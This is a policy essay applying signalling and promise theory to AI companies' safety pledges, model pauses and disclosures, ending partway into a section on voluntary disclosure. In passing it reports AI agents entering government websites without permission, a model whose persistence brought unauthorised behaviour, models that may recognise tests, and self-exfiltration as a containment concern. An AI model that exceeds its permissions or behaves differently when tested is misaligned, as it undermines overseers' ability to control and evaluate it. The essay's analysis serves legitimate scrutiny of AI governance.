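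Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey of such experiments, report that senders' most common message by far was "9", the highest available. Cai and Wang sorted subjects by how many steps ahead they reasoned. Few senders simply told the truth. Some exploited receivers who would believe them, and some allowed for receivers who expected exaggeration. Average earnings were close to what the theory implies, so the extra information did not make people better off overall.

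Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that subjects in Taiwan were also more honest than the theory predicts, although their behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler version of the game. Blume and colleagues also describe Battaglini and Makarov's test of Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience model. Adding a second listener made senders more honest in some cases and less honest in others, as the model predicted, and departures from the theory shrank as subjects gained experience.

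These results are only mildly encouraging about AI companies. Gneezy's subjects lied when the gains were large, and a company launching a model may have billions of dollars at stake. Companies also have rivals and are experienced at making public statements. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private biases address one receiver. Both senders exaggerated, the exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down. However, many people handle a company's statement, and some of them may refuse to approve a lie from which they personally gain little.

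### Where the models fit AI companies badly

In the basic model, the reader knows the speaker's bias. Readers of AI companies' safety statements disagree even about the direction of that bias. Some suspect the companies of playing down dangers so that they can release their models, while Altman accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers. A reader who does not know the direction of the bias cannot correct for it.

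The model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, which a company may not if its AI can recognise a test.

Safety also has several dimensions, which can make some costless statements credible. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to buy one, no matter which. The seller cannot credibly call both excellent, but can credibly say which is better, because either answer is equally good for sales. Saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI company that always wants more trust might be believable when it says that its protections are weaker against cyberattacks than against biological weapons. This works only if the company does not care which weakness it admits to. If regulators punish weakness in one area more severely, the company will say that the other is weaker.

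Lying can have consequences for a company, since staff may resent it and a false legal filing can bring a lawsuit. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. In this model, everyone exaggerates by a predictable amount, so expert readers can work out the truth while trusting readers are misled. This works only if there is no limit to how strong a claim can be. Once a company has called its AI model completely safe, it cannot exaggerate further, and a rival whose model is slightly less safe can make the same claim.

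Finally, these models mostly concern facts that are settled before anyone speaks, whereas a safety framework largely concerns what a company will do later. For statements of intention, Farrell and Rabin also ask whether a message is "self-committing", meaning that the speaker has a reason to carry it out once others believe it. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant she is going to has such a reason, because the friend will be there. A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model benefits as soon as regulators and customers believe the promise. When the model is ready, their belief gives the company no further reason to keep its word unless it would lose something by breaking it.

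## When a costly action makes a statement credible

A company can easily promise to hold back a dangerous model, but keeping the promise may be expensive. That expense can make the promise informative if it is greater for companies that don't mean what they say. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about why employers pay more for educated workers.

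In Spence's example, able workers produce 2, other workers produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but able workers find it easier, so each unit costs them 0.5, compared with 1 for other workers. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Able workers get the schooling because it costs them 0.75 and raises their wages by 1. Other workers don't, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Employers can therefore correctly identify able workers by their schooling.

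### A safety rule as a signal

Suppose a company can adopt a rule against releasing any model that fails certain tests. Keeping the rule costs a careful company 2, because it would have run the tests and fixed most of the faults anyway. Keeping the rule costs a careless company 8, because it has to delay launches it would otherwise have rushed. If readers believe that any company with the rule is careful, and that belief is worth 5 to a company, the careful company gains 3 by adopting the rule and the careless company would lose 3. Only the careful company therefore adopts it, which makes the readers' belief correct.

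If being believed is worth 10, the careful company gains 8 and the careless company gains 2. Both adopt the rule, and it no longer helps readers tell them apart. It may still make the careless company's models safer. The signal works when:

cost to the careful company < value of being believed < cost to the careless company

Readers may notice that the signal has become uninformative and reward it less. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and readers reward each company in proportion to the chance that it is careful. If every company had the rule, adopting it would be worth only 5, and careless companies would drop it until only a quarter of them still had it. A company with the rule would then have an 80% chance of being careful, and the reward would be 8, which is what the rule costs a careless company. All the careless companies would keep the rule only if full belief were worth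 16 or more. A rule therefore becomes weaker evidence as the reward for looking careful grows, for instance when a company is about to sell shares.

Readers learn nothing from an expensive act if it costs every company the same. If the rule cost both companies 4, both would adopt it for a prize of 5 and neither would for a prize of 3. Costs can also differ for an irrelevant reason. A rich company can afford a month's delay more easily than a struggling one, so a delay may be better evidence of wealth than of care.

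### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea of costly signals to AI. It defines them as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. Spence's workers, by contrast, bear the cost of their schooling even if they are honest. But a penalty for backing down can meet Spence's condition too, because a careless company is more likely to incur it. Suppose a company loses trust worth 10 if it breaks a promise. A careful company that expects a 5% chance of breaking it has an expected loss of 0.5, and a careless one that expects a 60% chance has an expected loss of 6. If making the promise gains a company 5, only the careful company will make it.

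CSET calls this mechanism "tying hands" and gives a public commitment to test AI models as one example. The penalty for breaking such a commitment depends on an audience noticing and caring, and a company may avoid it by rewriting the commitment first.

The other three mechanisms involve spending:

- A company pays sunk costs at the start, for example by building large facilities for testing models. A careless company with enough money could build them too, and leave them idle.
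- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing verification of its AI systems or to tools that account for the use of its chips. Each payment is new evidence, if outsiders can see it.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover them through what it does afterwards. CSET's example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily. A company that uses this to find faults gets some of its money back in fewer accidents, while one that ignores the faults does not.

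Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its first Claude model until a competitor released a similar product. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to Toner that the paper was damaging at a time when federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. She defended it as academic work, and senior figures at OpenAI then discussed removing her, according to the newspaper. On 17 November the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and she left the board. The paper was only one of several grievances, but Altman was right that criticism from a director carries unusual weight, because directors have more to lose than outsiders by criticising their own company.

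### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the company gave up in August 2026, when it slowed work on its model Astra. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Many smaller jobs waited while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. This is an installment cost, one paid over time, but outsiders cannot check that OpenAI is still paying it.

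OpenAI also limited access to Astra when it released the model in September. Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities, and the company warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The limits probably cost it some of those sales, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of the cost of the limits or the delay.

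The written rule required only some of this. Once a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls. It could argue that it had complied, because it listed those controls in the same post that announced the possible Critical rating, so the halt could have ended on the day it began. A forum post about the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

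In Astra's system card, OpenAI also cites the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. But the two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, not the crossing of a threshold. According to Forlini, a spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe.

The size of the sacrifice is also ambiguous, because a long pause can be evidence of earlier neglect as well as present care. OpenAI had not been monitoring all its training and test runs that used tools, and it learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened. A company with better controls would have had less to build and could have paused for less time. Anthropic made a related argument in August. Axios reports that the company saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in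 its own 186-page report. That may be true, but outsiders could not easily check the claim, and Anthropic gave up little by making it.

In late September OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

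The statement did not say what the bar was. News outlets also disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or abandoned it, which would greatly affect the cost. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

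### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. It gave up nine weeks of general sales, since the public could not buy a model of this class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it also offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The donations were a sunk cost. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it had to supply only the computing power, and they introduced large companies to a product they would later have to pay for.

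Anthropic kept the model for its own use. Its staff had been working with an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. The restriction therefore cost the company sales but did little to slow its research, whereas OpenAI's pause in August interrupted training.

No written rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged catastrophic risks to be low, and said it was withholding the model because its ability to find and exploit software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* objected to the pessimistic reading, that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release, and thought Anthropic might only be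 saying that the danger was a specific one outside the policy's main concerns.

On either reading, Anthropic chose to restrict the model when its policy allowed a wider release. That is some evidence about the company's character, but outsiders can't tell from it when the company will do the same again. With a written threshold, they would at least know what to look for.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

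In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later demanded that the company allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either, but a supplier should not decide which lawful uses were acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that the company could not in good conscience agree.

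The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so it could easily bear the loss of the contract. The designation was a larger threat because it could drive away customers that did business with the military. Anthropic challenged it in court in March. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

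Anthropic's safety framework did not require the refusal. The company's usage policy restricts surveillance and weapons work but lets it agree to different terms with governments, so Anthropic could have signed. The refusal also had no planned end date, unlike a delayed launch.

Anthropic's refusal is probably the hardest of the three acts to dismiss as a gesture, because the government had already threatened the company with penalties. But the refusal is evidence about which customers' demands Anthropic will resist, and only weak evidence about how it handles dangerous models. In the same month, as Axios noted, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model became too capable for its safety controls.

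### Rival explanations

All three acts brought the companies publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with cynics who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, noting that the company described Mythos as too dangerous for the public and then released a version with guardrails two months later. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) adds that the release came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to list its shares. Anthropic told Fortune that it released the model then because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

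Anthropic has a fair reply to the charge that it reversed itself. It describes Fable 5 as one version of a new model, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. The other version, Mythos 5, lacks the relevant safeguards and at first went only to a few trusted partners. In October, Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them advanced hacking tools. A company that wanted only headlines would have had little reason to keep these restrictions for six months.

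Anthropic also made some of its claims about Mythos checkable. It named flaws that the model had found and that maintainers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. For many unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will later let outsiders confirm that it had already written the details. These disclosures are good evidence that the model was powerful, but they don't establish why Anthropic withheld it.

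Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. In that case it gave up almost nothing by restricting access, and a careless company in the same position would have done the same. In April users were complaining that Claude had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of diverting scarce chips to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to an adjustment in the model's default level of reasoning. The users' suspicion is weak evidence about Mythos, but a shortage of computing power is a plausible reason to restrict any large new model. It is a less plausible reason for OpenAI's August pause, because that pause left planned training undone and the new monitoring needed more computing power.

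Legal exposure could also explain OpenAI's caution. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its framework for California and European rules applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, so ignoring a Critical rating might have had legal consequences. Fear of a lawsuit would make careful and careless companies act alike, so the pause would be evidence that the law works. But the legal risk of ignoring a Critical rating cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, before it had suggested that Astra might be Critical. It may still have feared being sued over another attack.

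OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. He thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. If careful researchers are more likely to leave a careless company, pressure from staff is one way carelessness is penalised, as Spence's condition requires.

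### Evidence that would separate them

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different behaviour. A company looking for publicity should prefer to announce dangers that make its product sound impressive, such as the ability to break into well-defended systems. A tendency to exceed instructions is less flattering, so OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of care than its decision about Astra. This evidence is not conclusive. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman had publicly called for a slowdown earlier that month, so releasing a model with known safety problems two weeks later would have been embarrassing. In CSET's terms, his statement may have tied the company's hands.

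A company short of chips can be expected to ration all use of a model, through prices, quotas or waiting lists, while a company worried about hackers would mainly restrict its use for hacking. Anthropic's arrangements since June fit the second pattern. Its restriction in April fits both, and records of its spare computing capacity that month would help show which explanation is right. A company that acts mainly from fear of the law would probably show less restraint where no rule applies and a lawsuit is unlikely.

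The most useful evidence would be internal release plans from before the safety problem appeared. OpenAI had announced no launch date for Astra when it first warned of a delay, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 27 days before its release were a sacrifice. If the model would not have been ready until September anyway, OpenAI gave up very little by delaying it.

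## What counts as a commitment: Anthropic's promise to pause

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework contained a promise to stop making its models more capable if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed the promise without ever announcing a pause under it, so outsiders can't judge it by what the company gave up, as they can with OpenAI's delay of Astra. They can instead ask what Anthropic led people to expect and whether it was free to change its mind.

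### What a promise requires

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the assurance they give. The promiser deliberately leads another person to expect an action, knowing that the other person wants to be sure of it, and both of them understand this. The promiser must then act as expected, unless the other person releases him or he has a special justification. Scanlon calls this the principle of fidelity.

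He distinguishes it from two weaker duties. Due care requires people not to create false expectations that could lead to significant losses for others. Loss prevention requires people who have created an expectation to take reasonable steps to protect others from losses it could cause, and an early warning may be enough. If a friend mentions that he will be driving to the airport on Friday and then changes his plans, he may owe you a phone call. If he promised to take you, he owes you the lift, and calling to cancel is not enough.

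Anthropic gave a warning of this kind by publishing the new policy before any model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The warning largely meets the duty of loss prevention, but it would not satisfy the principle of fidelity if Anthropic had promised people a pause.

Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, so the policy resembles a statement of intent. But a revisable promise can still commit its maker to something. A landlord who may raise the rent after a month's notice has still promised not to raise it tomorrow. Similarly, if everyone understood that Anthropic's board could change the policy, the company had promised to follow each version until it announced the next. It had promised more than that if people reasonably understood that it would pause when the time came.

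### The text from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built its first policy on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was the next level. Anthropic wrote that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling", or to delay releases, whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

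The procedure was fairly specific. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would stop training. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a better one, or after defining the next level and putting its security measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

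Anthropic expected its main requirements for ASL-3 to be "difficult, binding constraints". It separately described its internal forecasts of model capabilities as "not hard commitments", which suggests that it intended the rest as firmer commitments.

The policy gave Anthropic two ways out of its promise to pause. The board could amend the policy, though Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. In an "extreme emergency", the company might also loosen its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic would first consult governments and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

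An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. In a footnote about how to rate models, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Version 2, in October 2024, moved away from that position. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. This escape clause was in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented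 the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from the time, pointed out another narrowing. The 2023 policy had used "containment" to cover both theft and models that might copy themselves out of the company's control, but the new version covered only security.

Anthropic removed the general promise to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It divided its safeguards into those it would maintain whatever other companies did and those it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Protection against theft by the most capable governments is now one of the recommendations. Version 3.0 also introduced the risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

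Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
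- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

The promises apply if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its rivals are also careful, though Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true. They do not cover a close race against careless rivals, the case that worried people most. GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it is clearly ahead.

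Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it was free to pause in other circumstances too, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so. It already had that freedom, so the sentence is at most a statement of intent. Later in April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, and in May Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

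The changes to the threshold for automated AI research are more revealing, because Anthropic clarified it twice and both times chose the reading that a model would reach later. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose progress, which is harder to double. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a model can also meet the July threshold by being able to replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

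### What people were told

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's proposals, described the first policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". It said the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A reader in 2023 would have had no reason to think that the commitment depended on what rivals did.

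In a public exchange the same year, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the sentence containing the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that the ASL-3 security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so he could not see how they would ever force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, but said that the company had promised to wait if a dangerous model arrived before the security measures did.

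After the 2026 rewrite, critics quoted Hubinger's defence back at him. He answered that he had defended the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. This is a fair reading of his words. Habryka replied that the conditions had always left out the most important one, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came.

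Habryka also recalled Anthropic employees telling him privately, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company's hands and that he should hold the company to account. He said none of them had described the policy as conditional on other companies adopting similar ones. There is no public record of these conversations.

His recollection has some support. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this, though he could not recall hearing such assurances himself. GovAI also concluded that Anthropic had given this impression and failed to correct it. In Scanlon's terms, doing so is at least a failure of due care.

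The other disputed assurance is that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capability. Habryka believed the company had promised this and broken its word, and he said many employees denied it. According to him, they contrasted any such vague assurance with the scaling policy, which they called a real commitment. Another commenter wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had told early investors that the company would not advance the frontier, but gave no source.

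Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model may have encouraged the belief that it promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, but none of its published policies contains such a promise. Anthropic wrote in the first that its aim was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make their use safe. By October 2024 it was writing about managing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". The evidence for this promise is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a promise to pause.

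### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He disclosed that year that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He joined its staff full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for the change a month later.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. By his account, the policies were meant to give companies a reason to work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a race with careless rivals. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him, and that he hoped broad support for pausing under certain conditions would lead to regulation. This evidence supports his account of his own aims,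 but it does not show what Anthropic's readers understood.

His main argument is that a rigid rule helps only if its author predicted the future well. A company that promised the wrong thing may have to spend effort on measures that do little for safety, or may follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose. It may also turn its staff against safety work. He thinks this partly happened with security. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing model theft, and he worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

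He also gives the old policy credit. Anthropic had to make its models resistant to users seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many busy departments. He believes the company would have achieved less without a public target, and he thinks the target worked because it was ambitious and achievable. The next levels were generally understood to require protection against the best-resourced governments, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to provide it without stopping development, possibly for years.

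Anthropic makes a similar case in its official explanation, adding that a report by the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but wrote that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would help. Some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the public would be unlikely to treat it as a warning, because the evidence would be ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that situation might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky thinks a pause could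 be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust himself to specify them in advance.

He preferred to change the policy early because abandoning it at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at will, since this revision took a year of effort. That effort is evidence of internal resistance, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in changes to the policy.

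### The objections

Habryka's central objection is that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can delete the commitment before it applies. If Anthropic saw the policy as a description of its current plans, he argued, it should have said so and told people not to rely on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. He allows that Anthropic had partly done this, and thinks its softly binding commitments had been good for safety because the company had treated breaking them as a serious matter. Now, he writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". That goes slightly too far, since the promises about existing safeguards and the two conditional delays remain, but it reasonably describes what happened to the general pledge.

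Other critics said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone claiming a loss. But under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, the recipient of a promise does not have to prove a loss. It is enough that they wanted an assurance and the promiser deliberately gave one.

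The complaint is strongest for people who trusted Anthropic's statements between September 2023 and October 2024, when the published policy had no exception for ordinary competitors and the company was calling its commitment unilateral. After version 2, a careful reader could find the escape clause, but it was in footnote 18, where few readers would look. Anthropic withdrew an assurance without the agreement of the people who had received it. It did not break the promise in the plainest sense, because it is not known to have trained or released a model when its policy required a pause.

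Some commenters also challenged the argument about careless rivals. One pointed out that caution is a matter of conduct, so a company stops being careful if it moves as fast as a reckless competitor. This is a serious objection to any escape clause based on a company's good character. Anthropic can reply that it would still do more safety research than the competitor, but it then has to show that this research reduces the danger by more than its models increase it.

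Others objected that Anthropic treats the political climate as something it cannot influence. They argued that if no company can make AI safe alone, Anthropic's leaders should say so loudly and often. GovAI agrees that the company's advocacy of regulation falls short of what its own reasoning calls for, but recognises that the political environment is difficult.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reach a mixed verdict on the new policy, which they disliked at first but viewed more favourably as they studied it. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy this change without copying the new disclosures. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

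On the other side, they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they value its greater openness about the models it uses internally. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause, so they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their conclusion depends heavily on this prediction. Someone who gave the old promise a one-in-three chance of working when it mattered could reasonably think Anthropic had given up something valuable.

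### How a promise can distort the test that triggers it

Karnofsky's most important claim is that the policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but outsiders have only his word for that.

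The prospect of a long pause puts pressure on a company to demand stronger evidence before declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose accidents or scandal would eventually cost the company 100 if it carried on unchanged with a model that had crossed the threshold. If declaring the threshold crossed costs 5, because the company only has to improve its filters, it should make the declaration whenever it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 5%. If the declaration means a long pause that costs 60, it should wait until the chance is above 60%. The same ambiguous test results would then lead to a different conclusion, without anyone having to lie.

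The size of the penalty also affects what a reader can learn from a company's statements. If declaring that a model has crossed the threshold carries a large penalty, a company that does so is probably very worried, so the declaration is strong evidence of danger. But a statement that the model is below the threshold is weak evidence of safety, because the company would say the same even if it thought there was a 50% chance the model was above it. With a smaller penalty, the statement becomes stronger evidence of safety and the declaration becomes weaker evidence of danger.

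Anthropic's record offers a partial test. Under version 2, the company was supposed to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. It followed this rule in 2025 when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards, a burden it could bear. On 10 February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one.

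The pattern fits Karnofsky's account of the pressure but does not prove it. The decision may have been correct. Crossing that threshold would also have required a detailed written case about the risks of misaligned models, which is much less than a pause. Anthropic also published a report on sabotage by the model, which covered some of the same material. It had promised such reports because it did not want to rely only on its own subjective assessments.

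By dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic weakened one reason to understate danger. Other reasons remain, since customers and investors prefer safe products, and a "highly capable" rating still brings extra duties. The drawback is that honesty is easier partly because admitting danger now has smaller consequences. GovAI points out that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people less than a pause would.

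Another way to deal with the distortion is to let someone else judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. The penalty could then stay high without influencing the verdict, provided the judge did not depend on the company for money or access. Karnofsky is open to outside review, but points out that Anthropic has little experience of it and that suitable reviewers are scarce. Ambiguous evidence would also remain a problem, because an independent judge would still have to decide how much doubt justifies a pause.

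### Three readings of the pledge

The pledge can be read as a literal commitment, as a coordination signal meant to make other companies act similarly, or as a group marker that showed Anthropic's loyalty to people worried about AI. These three readings lead to different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Literal promise | Anthropic meets each requirement or pauses, even at high cost. | It met the ASL-3 requirements in 2025, then dropped the pledge before the harder ones applied. |
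| Coordination signal | Anthropic promotes the policy to others and retreats if they do not match it. | It did both, but in 2023 it called the policy unilateral. |
| Group marker | The pledge wins trust among safety advocates and changes little inside the company. | It won trust, but the company also did expensive work to comply. |

The literal reading correctly predicted Anthropic's behaviour for more than two years, while the requirements were achievable. A company that never meant to comply would have had little reason to build the ASL-3 safeguards, which involved much of its staff. The literal reading failed on the most important part, the promise to pause, when compliance was expected to require halting development rather than improving filters.

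The coordination reading explains more of the later history. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it wanted its approach to be "exportable", and both its escape clause and its reasons for version 3.0 concern what rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an outside review, says that Anthropic's policy probably did a lot to prompt others like it. But the other companies were more willing to copy the document than to accept the burden of pausing. This reading also fits the first version poorly, because a company that wanted to offer others a conditional bargain would normally state the condition, and Anthropic instead refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse.

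The group-marker reading explains why staff reportedly cited the policy in conversation as a reason to trust Anthropic, and why people felt betrayed when it changed. It does not explain the engineering work, or why Anthropic would publicly give up a marker that required little of it until a threshold was crossed, and so anger the people whose trust the marker had won. Karnofsky's account explains this better. He says the pledge was already affecting decisions inside the company about what to build and how to describe the risks.

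## System cards and risk reports as voluntary disclosure

A company can claim anything about a model that nobody else can test, but it cannot safely lie about a test result that others can verify. It can only publish that result or withhold it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that in this situation nearly every company should publish, including those with poor results.

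### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose each company tests its model once, and every safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If a company publishes its score, readers trust it exactly as much as that score deserves. If it doesn't, they trust it as much as the average silent company deserves.

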